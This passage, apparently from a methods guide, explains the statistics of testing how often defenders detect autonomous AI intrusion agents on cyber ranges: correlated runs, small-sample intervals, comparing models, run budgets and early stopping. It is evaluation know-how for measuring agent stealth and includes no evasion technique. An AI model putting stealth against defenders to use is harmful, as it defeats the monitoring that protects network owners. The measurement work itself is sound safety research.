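| 5 batches of 10 | 2.8 | 18 |
| 2 batches of 25 | 5.8 | 9 |

Adding runs to each batch can't make up for having few batches. As the batch size m grows, the equivalent number of independent runs approaches the number of batches divided by ρ, so five batches at ρ = 0.2 can't be equivalent to more than 25 independent runs. A tester with a fixed budget should prefer many short sessions on different days.

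Comparing two agents is easier if each batch contains equal numbers of runs by both. A strict analyst on shift then raises both detection rates, and much of the effect cancels in the difference between them. The design effect above applies to each agent's own rate, and using it for the difference would overstate the uncertainty.

To estimate ρ, the tester compares the spread of the batch rates with the spread that chance would produce. Erdem's Claude runs give a rough example if the two halves are treated as batches of 50. The rates of 84% and 54% have a variance of 0.045. The variance within the halves averages 0.195, so chance alone would contribute about 0.195/50 = 0.004 to the variance of the rates. The remaining 0.041 is the variance between batches, so ρ = 0.041/(0.041 + 0.195) = 0.17. Even this modest-looking ρ gives a design effect of 1 + 49 × 0.17 = 9.3, which means the 100 runs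 give about as much information as 11 independent runs. Two batches are far too few for a reliable estimate, though, and an outage shifts the rates more than ordinary drift does.

Runs can also cluster by scenario. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) grouped repeated runs by question on GAIA, a set of agent tasks, and found intraclass correlations between 0.304 and 0.774, depending on the model. They treat a high value as good because it means that an agent's repeated attempts at the same question agree. But a high value also means that repeated runs tell a tester less about an agent's stealth on networks outside the test. With ten runs on each of ten scenarios, those correlations would give design effects of 3.7 and 8.0, so the 100 runs would be worth about 27 or 13 independent ones. This reduction does not apply if the tester wants only the average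 rate on those ten scenarios, because the differences between them then add no uncertainty.

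## Putting an interval on a small number of runs

If the defenders detect an agent in two of ten independent runs, the best single estimate of its detection rate is 20%, but very different rates could easily have produced the same result. A 95% interval gives a range of plausible rates, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. Almost any method works with thousands of runs, but the one in most textbooks can be badly wrong with only five or ten.

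### Where the textbook formula fails

For x detections in n runs, the observed rate is p̂ = x/n, and the textbook interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The square root is the standard error, which estimates how far the observed rate typically falls from the true one. The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which describes the observed rate well only when there are many runs.

With 0 detections in 5 runs, the standard error is zero and the interval is 0% to 0%. Taken literally, this would prove that the defenders never catch the agent. With 1 detection in 5, the interval is −15% to 55%.

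These odd results are common. Suppose an agent has a true detection rate of 10% and makes five runs. In 59% of such tests (0.9⁵), nobody detects any of the five runs, and the zero-width interval misses the true rate. The interval also misses it in the rare tests with three or more detections, so this "95%" interval contains the true rate only 40% of the time.

More runs make the textbook interval more reliable, but not steadily. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that the textbook 95% interval contains a true rate of 50% in 95.1% of cases with 17 runs, 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40. Many textbooks allow the formula if one expects at least five (or ten) results of each kind. With 40 runs at a true rate of 50%, one expects 20 of each, yet the interval still contains the true rate less than 95% of the time. The condition also depends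 on the true rate, which the tester doesn't know.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same problem in simulated evaluations of language models. They drew true success rates at random between 0% and 100% and generated test results for 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed results to see how much the rate varies, also contained the true rate less than 95% of the time. For a result of 0 in 5, the bootstrap also gives an interval of zero width, because every new sample consists of five zeros.

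### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval takes the standard error from each candidate for the true rate instead of the observed one. It keeps every p for which p̂ lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. With z = 1.96, solving for p gives

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± [z√n/(n + z²)] × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n)).

The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for x detections in n runs uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the detection rate at which x or more detections would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer would. These limits equal the 2.5% point of Beta(x, n − x + 1) and the 97.5% point of Beta(x + 1, n − x). With no detections the lower limit is 0%, and with a detection in every run the upper limit is 100%.

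A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which is a distribution of how plausible each rate was before the test. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible and leads to the distribution Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1) after the test. The Jeffreys prior gives extra weight to rates near 0% and 100% and leads to Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½). The interval is the central 95% of the resulting distribution. Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies in the interval. A Wilson or Clopper–Pearson interval doesn't support that statement, because its 95% refers to how often the method's intervals contain the true rate over many experiments.

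| Method | 0 detections in 10 runs | 2 detections in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0% to 0% | −4.8% to 44.8% |
| Wilson | 0% to 27.8% | 5.7% to 51.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 30.8% | 2.5% to 55.6% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.2% to 28.5% | 6.0% to 51.8% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0% to 21.7% | 4.4% to 50.3% |

When the defenders catch the agent in 2 of 10 runs, all the methods except the textbook formula give similar intervals for the true detection rate, from about 5% to about 50%. Choosing among these methods matters much less than avoiding the textbook formula.

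The Wilson interval is a sensible default for a published detection rate. Brown and colleagues recommend it or the Jeffreys interval for up to 40 runs, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend it or the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. For larger samples, Brown and colleagues suggest adding two detections and two non-detections to the data and then applying the textbook formula. This shortcut also works tolerably for small samples, and for 2 detections in 10 runs it gives 4.9% to 52.2%.

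The Wilson interval is less reliable when the true detection rate is close to 0% or 100%, and a very stealthy agent's rate may well be close to 0%. If an agent with a true detection rate of 1.7% is detected once in ten runs, the Wilson interval starts at 1.8% and just misses the true rate. For ten runs at that rate, the interval contains the true rate only 84% of the time. The Jeffreys interval has a similar problem when there are no detections, so Brown and colleagues suggest replacing its upper limit in that case with the Clopper–Pearson limit, which for ten runs is 30.8% instead of 21.7%.

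A 95% Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. This guarantee makes the interval wider, and Brown and colleagues call the method "wastefully conservative" for anyone who does not need it. A buyer who will accept a monitoring system only if its miss rate is below a stated limit needs the guarantee.

The Bayesian interval is most useful when the rate feeds into a further calculation or when earlier tests provide solid information. Researchers disagree about how much of that information to put in the prior. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors so that only the test results determine the interval. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, argue, in effect, that evaluators usually know something about how a model will do, and that treating all rates as equally likely is often hard to defend. The choice matters when there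 are few runs. Suppose a stack has caught similar agents about half the time, and the tester expresses this as Beta(5, 5), which has the weight of about ten earlier runs. After five runs without a detection, the posterior mean of the detection rate is 5/15 = 33%, compared with 1/7 = 14% under a uniform prior. A report that uses an informative prior should therefore also show the uniform result, since a reader may not agree that the earlier agents were similar.

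Bayesian intervals also work for results with more than two outcomes. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) describes the method for graded answers, and it applies equally well to the four-cell table of success and detection. Suppose ten runs produce four undetected successes, two noisy successes, one noisy failure and three quiet failures. With a prior that treats every mix of the four outcomes as equally plausible, the share of successes that go undetected has a Beta(5, 3) distribution, with a 95% interval of 29% to 90%. The interval is wide because only six of the ten runs succeeded.

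### When no run ends in detection

"Never detected" is probably the most tempting claim in a stealth test, and it needs an upper limit. If the true detection rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Any higher rate would have produced at least one detection in more than 95% of such tests. For larger n, the rule of three approximates the limit as 3/n. It works because ln(0.05) is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

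| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the detection rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |

So after ten clean runs, the defenders may still catch the agent about one time in four. The same formula applies whenever every run has the same result. GPT-6.2 Astra reached its goal in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 22% (1 − 0.05^(1/12)).

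The rule of three is cautious because its limit is always slightly too high. Below about 20 runs it is too crude, and the exact formula is just as easy to use. The rule applies only when there are no detections. With ten runs, the exact limit is 26% for zero detections and 39% for one.

One-sided and two-sided limits are easy to mix up. For 0 in 10, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 26%, while the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval ends at 30.8%. The two-sided limit is higher because the method allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, even though the true rate can't fall below the interval's lower limit of 0%. Either figure is defensible if the tester chooses the method before the test and names it in the report.

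The sample size should count only the runs in which a detection could have happened. The defence in the *AgentShield* study caught all 43 successful attacks on the two commercial models, which gives an upper limit of 6.7% on its miss rate. Using all 864 runs on those models would lower the limit to 0.35%, but most of those runs contained no successful attack to catch. Even 6.7% is optimistic, because the 43 attacks include repeats and translations of the same attacks.

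Dependence between runs is a bigger problem when every run is clean, because the tester can't estimate the correlation from identical results. The estimate has to come from other tests with the same stack. With 20 clean runs in two batches of ten and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 20 runs are equivalent to about seven independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 14% to roughly 34%.

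### Three in ten against six in ten

The earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's corporate range in 3 of 10 attempts, and the later version completed it in 6 of 10. Ten runs per version is too few to say much about how they differ. These rates measure completion rather than stealth, but the same arithmetic would apply to detections.

The Wilson intervals are 11% to 60% for the earlier version and 31% to 83% for the later one. Fisher's exact test compares the two versions directly and gives the p-value of 37% mentioned earlier. There are 167,960 ways to choose which nine of the 20 attempts succeed, and 62,120 of them divide the successes between the two versions at least this unevenly.

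A p-value of 0.37 doesn't show that the two versions are equally good. An interval for the difference makes this clearer. Newcombe's method, which Bowyer and colleagues mention as a better alternative to the textbook one, combines the two Wilson intervals. The gap between each limit and its observed rate enters like a side of a right-angled triangle:

- lower limit: 0.30 − √((0.60 − 0.31)² + (0.60 − 0.30)²) = −0.12
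- upper limit: 0.30 + √((0.83 − 0.60)² + (0.30 − 0.11)²) = 0.60

(The limits come from unrounded figures.) The later version could be 12 percentage points worse or 60 points better.

With uniform priors, a Bayesian analysis gives a 90% probability that the later version has the higher completion rate. This looks much stronger than the p-value of 0.37 from Fisher's test, partly because that p-value covers gaps in both directions. The one-directional p-value is 0.18, compared with a 10% probability that the earlier version is really the better one. The rest of the difference arises because Fisher's test is conservative. Bowyer and colleagues cite a proof that it is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with extremely conservative priors, which assume one model to be perfect and the other hopeless. The 90% is the more useful number for someone who has to choose between the two versions today, but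 it does not justify announcing that the success rate has doubled.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the same range in 3 of 10 attempts. On this evidence, the later Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is exactly as uncertain as its lead over its predecessor.

Such comparisons get little attention in the literature on evaluation statistics. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a statistics package called evalstats and says it has no recommended interval for two unpaired sets of results, which it calls uncommon in AI evaluation. Repeated runs on a single cyber range nearly always produce unpaired results, though these may be uncommon where two models answer the same thousand questions.

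Some testers skip the interval for the difference and check whether the two agents' separate intervals overlap. *Don't Pass@k* advises declaring a difference only if they don't. This rule is conservative, so it can miss real differences. For example, if defenders detect one agent in 15 of 50 runs and another in 26 of 50, the Wilson intervals, 19% to 44% and 39% to 65%, overlap, but the interval for the difference runs from 3 to 39 percentage points and excludes zero.

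Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is unsafe with few runs. Suppose the defenders detect agent A in 60 of 100 runs and agent B in 2 of 5. A's interval of 50% to 69% lies inside B's interval of 12% to 77%, but only because B's interval is so wide after five runs. A tester who wants to claim that two agents are equally stealthy should state beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that the interval for the difference excludes anything larger.

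### Intervals over several scenarios

With several scenarios, the width of the interval depends on whether the tester wants the average detection rate for those scenarios or for the wider range of networks they represent. Suppose an agent makes ten runs on each of ten scenarios, the defenders detect it in half of the runs, and half of the total variance lies between scenarios (an intraclass correlation of 0.5). The standard error is then about 3.5 percentage points for the average over these ten scenarios and 11.7 points for the average over the wider range of networks.

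Mustahsan and colleagues give the right formula for the second question. The variance of the average is σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT), where σ_b² is the variance between scenarios, σ_w² the variance within them, n the number of scenarios and T the number of runs on each. But earlier in the paper they recommend the textbook standard error, which treats all nT runs as independent. In the example, that standard error is 5 points, which is too large for the first question and less than half the correct value for the second.

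One remedy is to resample whole scenarios, a form of bootstrap. The tester draws ten scenarios at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and averages the results of every run from each scenario drawn. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages is the interval. This method needs no assumption about how detection rates are distributed, but it does assume the scenarios resemble a random sample from the networks of interest. The interval also tends to be too narrow when there are few scenarios. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, intervals from both the bootstrap and a standard correction for grouping contained the true rate less often than they should when samples were small.

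Only a hierarchical Bayesian model did, and it had an advantage because the researchers had generated the data from the same model they used to analyse them. When they tried priors that did not match the data, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the textbook ones.

A hierarchical model gives each scenario its own detection rate and treats these rates as draws from a common distribution. In its simplest form,

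detections in scenario t ~ Binomial(n_t, p_t), with p_t ~ Beta(mφ, (1 − m)φ).

Here m is the average detection rate over all scenarios of this kind, and φ controls how similar the scenarios are. The intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + φ), so φ = 4 gives a correlation of 0.2. The software estimates m and φ from all the runs together, and the interval for m is the one to report.

The model also improves each scenario's estimate by moving it towards the average, giving more weight to the average when the scenario has few runs. Suppose m is 50% and φ is 4. A scenario with no detections in 3 runs has an estimate of (0 + 2)/(3 + 4) = 29%, while one with no detections in 30 runs has an estimate of (0 + 2)/(30 + 4) = 6%. The observed rate is 0% in both, but 30 runs are much stronger evidence than 3 that the true rate is near 0%.

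AISI built its HiBayES framework for this kind of model, with small, expensive tests in mind. *HiBayES* notes that solving a single task can cost hundreds of dollars. In one demonstration, Luettgau and colleagues estimated the overall performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and about 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions right. Pooling all the answers gives 78%, which is close to the reasoning score because there were over five times as many reasoning questions. The hierarchical model puts the overall figure midway between the two domains, which is closer to what most people would mean by overall performance.

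A second demonstration used repeated runs on GAIA, the same set of agent tasks that Mustahsan and colleagues used, typically with ten runs for each task and model. On most tasks, the models either always succeeded or always failed. A simple binomial model can't reproduce that pattern, and a beta-binomial model, the one above with predictors such as task difficulty added, fitted the results better. StealthBench has the same pattern, so the beta-binomial is the natural choice for stealth data too.

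When a hierarchical model is fitted to only two or three scenarios, the data contain almost no information about how much scenarios differ, so the result depends mainly on the prior for that spread. The prior in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet demonstration made differences of more than a few percentage points between the two domains unlikely, but thousands of answers easily outweighed it. With five runs per stealth scenario, the same prior might pull the estimates for all the scenarios to nearly the same rate. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the prior before the analysis, which would reveal the problem. According to its documentation, HiBayES is likewise meant for people who have already explored their data.

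### StealthBench with every task counted equally

Pooling runs also caused a problem in StealthBench. Dawson and Wood planned equal numbers of runs on every task, but after the reruns some models had ten valid runs on one task and five on another. They argue that this does not bias comparisons because they divide each model's successes by its own number of valid runs. Dividing corrects for differences in the total number of runs, but not for one model having a larger share of its runs on easy tasks.

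Claude Opus 4.8 had 117 valid runs across 14 tasks. It succeeded safely in 63 of the 70 runs on seven of the tasks and in none of the 47 runs on the other seven. Its published safe success rate is 63/117 = 53.8%. Weighting each task equally, as the original plan implied, gives 45.0%, because the average rate is 90% on the first seven tasks and 0% on the rest.

The next table repeats this calculation for all eight models, using the rates that Dawson and Wood published for each task.

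| Model | Published safe success rate | Every task counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.8% | 45.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 52.5% | 43.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | 50.4% | 42.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 41.1% | 34.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.8% | 34.3% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 34.8% | 29.5% |

Nemotron and DeepSeek keep their published rates because they made exactly five runs on every task. Both now rank above Qwen, which was ahead of them in the published table. Trinity, which shared last place with Sol, is now last by almost five points. The unequal run counts therefore biased the comparison, although the paper's main finding, that no model exceeds 54%, still holds and is now stronger. Equal weighting also has a drawback, because Kimi's single valid run on one task now counts as much as its ten runs on another.

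The new ranking is still very uncertain. Treating Opus's 117 runs as independent gives a Wilson interval of 45% to 63%. Resampling whole tasks gives a wider interval of roughly 21% to 69% around the new figure of 45.0%. It is wider because Opus's rate on a task is usually either 0% or 100%, and a different selection of tasks could easily have included more of one or the other.

Comparing models task by task removes much of this uncertainty, since all of them faced the same 14 tasks. Opus leads Kimi by 1.3 points on average, with a 95% interval of about −6 to 9 points, so the data don't show which of them is better. Opus's five-point lead over Nemotron comes from a single task involving a sign-in system, where Opus succeeded safely in all ten runs and Nemotron in one of five. Their rates are identical on 12 of the other 13 tasks, and Nemotron is ahead on the remaining one. Without the sign-in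 task, Nemotron would move from fifth place in the published table to first, with 41.5% against 40.8% for Opus, 40.5% for Kimi and 40.0% for GLM.

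## Choosing how many runs to make

The number of runs a stealth test needs depends on whether it is meant to estimate a detection rate, show that defenders almost never catch an agent, or show that one agent is stealthier than another.

### Run counts for different claims

These counts assume independent runs and 95% confidence. The counts for comparisons also assume 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists.

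| Claim | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Detection rate to within 10 points, if it is near 50% | about 96 |
| Detection rate to within 5 points, if it is near 50% | about 384 |
| Detection rate below 10% | 29, with no detection |
| Detection rate below 5% | 59, with no detection |
| Detection rate below 1% | 299, with no detection |
| One agent at 80%, another at 20% | 10 per agent |
| One agent at 80%, another at 40% | 23 per agent |
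| One agent at 50%, another at 30% | 93 per agent |
| One agent at 50%, another at 40% | 388 per agent |

The first two rows come from the textbook interval, which is accurate enough for planning at these sizes. If h is its half-width, solving the formula for n gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/h².

With p = 0.5 and h = 0.10, the number of runs needed is 3.84 × 0.25/0.01 = 96. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many runs. A rate of 50% requires the most runs, while a rate of 20% needs only about 61 for the same ±10 points.

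For the claims about low detection rates, setting the chance of n runs without a detection, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5% gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). For p = 0.05, that is 2.996/0.0513 = 58.4, so the test needs 59 runs. An agent that defenders catch in 1% of runs would get through all 59 unnoticed only 55% of the time (0.99⁵⁹), so nearly half of such tests would fail to support the true claim that its detection rate is below 5%. A tester who expects an occasional detection can plan 93 runs and allow one detection, and the same agent would pass that test 76% of the time.

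Comparing two agents takes more runs because both rates are uncertain. If p̄ is the average of the two rates, the number of runs per agent is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the agents are equally stealthy, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power to detect the assumed difference. For rates of 50% and 30%, the calculation is (1.358 + 0.571)²/0.04 = 93 runs per agent. Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative, needs about 103.

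Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's corporate range in 3 and 6 of 10 attempts. If their true rates were 30% and 60%, then by this formula each version would have needed 42 attempts to detect the difference, and ten attempts each gave about a 26% chance of detecting it. The top two models in StealthBench were 1.3 points apart, and confirming a gap that small would take about 23,000 independent runs per model.

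Detecting a 10-point difference between two rates takes more runs than estimating one rate to within 10 points, and the two are easy to confuse. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for simulated robots, correctly puts the interval near 50% at about ±30 points for 10 trials and ±10 for 100, but then recommends at least 100 trials per task for resolving differences smaller than 10 points between two control policies. On a single task, 100 trials of each policy would detect a gap between 50% and 40% only about 29% of the time.

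Correlated runs raise all these numbers. The simplest correction is to multiply by the design effect, here with an intraclass correlation of 0.2:

| Independent runs | In batches of two | In batches of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 71 | 166 |
| 93 | 112 | 261 |
| 96 | 116 | 269 |

The correction is probably too severe for a claim based on clean runs. If detection rates vary between batches as in the beta-binomial model, 11 clean batches of ten (110 runs instead of 166) would be enough to show a rate below 5%. The correction is also too severe for a comparison in which every batch contains both agents.

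### Nine runs for a two-point gain

Published advice on run counts often gives much smaller numbers. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that about 9 runs per agent are enough to detect a 2-point improvement, and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. These figures are correct for the test the paper studied, but would badly mislead someone who applied them to a cyber range.

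In their study, a run is one pass through all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for coding agents to fix. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and made ten runs with each of the 12 combinations, for a total of 60,000 task attempts. Each combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

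The number of runs needed per agent is n = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ]², where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the gap to detect. With σ = 1.5 and Δ = 2, the formula gives 8.8, or 9 runs. Halving Δ to 1 raises this to 36 runs. At 500 attempts per run, 9 runs contain 4,500 attempts per agent and 36 runs contain 18,000.

A pass has a small σ because it averages 500 outcomes. A single intrusion run has only one outcome, detected or not, and its standard deviation is about 50 percentage points when the detection rate is near 50%. With σ = 50 and Δ = 2, the same formula gives about 9,800 runs per agent. Ten runs per agent are enough to distinguish a detection rate of 80% from one of 20%, but not 52% from 50%.

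Even 500 intrusion runs on one network would not be equivalent to one of these passes. The model DeepSWE-preview on the R2E-Gym scaffold, one of the 12 combinations, solved 34.4% of tasks on average. If every task had been equally hard for it, the standard deviation between passes would have been 2.1 points (√(0.344 × 0.656/500)), but it was 1.5. It was lower because some tasks were solved nearly every time and others almost never, so their results changed little from pass to pass. Runs on a single network with a rate near 50% would not have that reduction.

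Some entries in Bjarnason and colleagues' table, such as those for a 10-point improvement, are for only one run per agent. They apply only if σ is already known, because σ can't be estimated from a single run. Borrowing σ from another benchmark is risky. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), which studies methods for automatically improving agents, reports that detecting a 1.2-point gap with 80% power takes 33 independent runs of each method on a spreadsheet benchmark and 181 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

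*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) is a closer model for a stealth test. It made 52 runs per pairing on a single coding task and scored each result on a continuous scale, which usually gives more information than a pass or fail. A stealth test could similarly record time to detection, provided the analysis accounts for runs that end before anyone notices the agent.

### More scenarios or more repeats

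A tester who can afford 100 runs could make all of them on one network, or ten on each of ten networks, or one on each of a hundred. If the claim concerns one particular network, all the runs belong there. If it concerns an agent's stealth on networks in general, the variance of the average detection rate over K scenarios with T runs each is

σ_b²/K + σ_w²/(KT),

where σ_b² and σ_w² are again the variances between and within scenarios. With a fixed total of B = KT runs, the second term is σ_w²/B however the tester divides them. Only the first term changes, and it shrinks as K grows. So the tester should use as many scenarios as possible.

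In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues with 400 runs in total, making four runs on each of 100 questions gives a standard error 68% lower than making 40 runs on each of ten. They assume that the variance between questions, σ_b², is five times the variance within a question, σ_w². They call this ratio typical, but it implies an intraclass correlation of 0.83, higher than any they measured. Using more questions with fewer runs each would still help at their lowest measured correlation, 0.304, where the standard error would be 61% lower.

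The next table extends the earlier example of ten scenarios with ten runs each to show when repeats stop helping. The average detection rate is again 50% and the intraclass correlation is 0.5, so both variances are 0.125.

| Scenarios | Runs on each | Total runs | Standard error for networks in general | Standard error for these scenarios only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 15.8 points | 11.2 points |
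| 10 | 5 | 50 | 12.2 points | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 11.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 11.3 points | 1.6 points |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 6.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points | 3.5 points |

With ten scenarios, going from 100 runs to 500 reduces the standard error of the general estimate by less than half a point. More runs of the same scenarios cannot bring it below 11.2 points, which is √(0.125/10). Every extra run does improve the estimate of the average over those ten scenarios alone.

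StealthBench's scores show how quickly repeat runs can stop helping. Nemotron 3 Ultra made exactly five runs on each of the 14 tasks, and the rates Dawson and Wood published give a variance of about 0.05 within tasks and 0.205 between them. The intraclass correlation is therefore 0.80, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's results give nearly the same value. For Nemotron's safe success rate on tasks of this kind in general, the standard error would be 13.5 points with one run per task, 12.4 with five, and 12.1 with unlimited runs. The 56 additional runs therefore reduced it by about one point. They helped much more in estimating the average over these 14 tasks, where the standard error fell from 6.0 points to 2.7.

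*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found a similar limit for programming problems. It reports that the benefit of repetition has a ceiling of between 1.05 and 1.71, depending on the model. If these figures are factors by which the variance can shrink, as the paper's subtitle suggests, even unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by at most 24% (1 − 1/√1.71).

A test still needs some repeats. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If the five results always agreed, one run per task would give the exact score with a fifth of the runs. But a tester can't find out whether they agree without repeating some tasks, so the paper uses some of the planned runs for repeats. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* recommends a pilot with two or three runs per problem.

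Such a small pilot tends to overstate the differences between scenarios. On GAIA's hardest questions, Mustahsan and colleagues' estimate of GPT-4o's intraclass correlation fell from 0.428 with two runs per question to 0.304 with 64. Their formula uses the raw variance of the question averages, which includes some chance variation between runs. That part shrinks as runs are added, and subtracting σ_w²/T from the raw variance corrects for it. Without that correction, a tester may conclude from a pilot that repeat runs are less useful than they are.

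Ho's *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing* tested four models on two networks and attributes 22% of the variance in safety scores to models doing better on one network than on the other. It concludes that the benchmark needs more scenarios. Each model ran only once on each network, though, so the 22% also includes any variation between runs of the same model on the same network. More scenarios would reduce the effect of both sources of variance, but the data can't show how much repeating runs without adding scenarios would help.

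All of this treats a new scenario as costing no more than another run, which is rarely true of cyber ranges. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, according to Engadget. If a scenario costs c_s to build and each run costs c_r, the best number of runs per scenario is

T = √((c_s/c_r) × (σ_w²/σ_b²)).

If a scenario costs as much as 100 runs, the best number of runs per scenario is √(100 × 0.05/0.205), or about five, based on Nemotron's variances in StealthBench. For a range as expensive as Zero Energy, the best number would be much higher, and the tester would learn a lot about one network but little about others.

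Once the scenarios are fixed, dividing the runs equally between them may waste some. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) proposes running a pilot on every task, then giving more of the remaining runs to tasks with mixed results. This is sensible for estimating the average over a fixed set, since a scenario in which the defenders always catch the agent contributes no uncertainty. But three identical results don't prove that a scenario is uniform, so every scenario should get a few of the later runs. The tester should also decide in advance how much weight to give the pilot relative to the later runs, because a weight that depends on the pilot's results can bias the average.

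When no more scenarios are available, varying the set-up may be more useful than repeating it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examined this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, where differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Its procedure allocated the budget to new questions until all 200 were in use, and only then to different prompt wordings. Someone testing stealth who wants to generalise beyond one scaffold could likewise use the next runs to test a second scaffold.

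### What the runs cost

The same claim can cost a few dollars or several thousand. StealthBench cost $345.42 for 771 runs, including the panel of judges, or about $0.45 per run. Zero Energy took GPT-6.2 Astra a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, according to Help Net Security. Multiplying these figures by the counts in the first table gives:

| Claim | Runs | At StealthBench's average | At GPT-6.2 Astra's Zero Energy medians |
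|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate below 10% | 29 | $13 | $4,900 and 447 hours |
| Detection rate below 5% | 59 | $27 | $9,900 and 909 hours |
| Detection rate below 1% | 299 | $135 | $50,200 and 4,605 hours |
| 50% against 30%, two agents | 186 | $84 | $31,200 and 2,864 hours |

On one copy of the range, 909 hours of runs would take 38 days. Ten separate copies would take less than four days, but the runs would then share the same few days of server load and rule updates, which could make them more alike.

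The cost of a test depends on the model. In StealthBench, the agent cost from about $0.25 per run with Qwen 3.7 Plus to $0.71 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the judges added about $0.08, so 59 runs would cost between $19 and $47. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's medians were $429 and 42.6 hours per run, so 59 runs would cost about $25,300 and take about 2,500 hours.

The Zero Energy totals are rough because they use medians. A total depends on the mean, and a few very long runs can raise the mean well above the median. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50, less than a third of the $168 median, and the press reports don't give the cost of the slowest. Mathur describes the $168 as the median cost of a successful run. Unsuccessful runs may cost more, since an agent that never reaches its goal can continue until its budget runs out. But a test that stops when the defenders notice the agent would save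 part of the cost of every detected run.

The largest omitted cost is probably that of defenders, since neither test had anyone watching for the agent. Paying one analyst an assumed $50 an hour to watch a range for all 909 hours would cost about $45,000, more than four times the cost of running the model. Neither figure covers building and resetting the networks, licensing security software, checking the transcripts, or repeating excluded runs.

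### Stopping early

The usual intervals and tests are designed for a number of runs chosen without looking at the results. They are not valid if the tester, to avoid more runs, checks the results after every run and stops as soon as they look good. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), which evaluates AI players in games with hidden information, makes this point about fixed-sample intervals, and *AdapBench* (2026) makes it about tests of software speed.

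Suppose a tester wants to show that the detection rate is below 10% and plans 29 runs. The defenders catch the agent once, so the tester extends the test to 46 runs, the number needed for a plan that allows one detection. After a second detection, the tester extends it to 61, the number needed for a plan that allows two. Each plan alone has a false-claim rate below 5%. But if the true rate is exactly 10%, the agent first passes at 29 runs 4.7% of the time, at 46 runs 2.5% of the time, and at 61 runs 1.8% of the time, so the overall false-claim rate is 9.0%. At that true detection rate, a tester willing to keep extending the test without limit would be certain to get a pass eventually.

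One remedy is to treat the test as a series of bets. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the detection rate is 10% or more. If the tester expects a rate of around 2%, the stake changes after every run by the ratio of the two probabilities:

- after an undetected run, multiply it by 0.98/0.90 = 1.089
- after a detection, multiply it by 0.02/0.10 = 0.2

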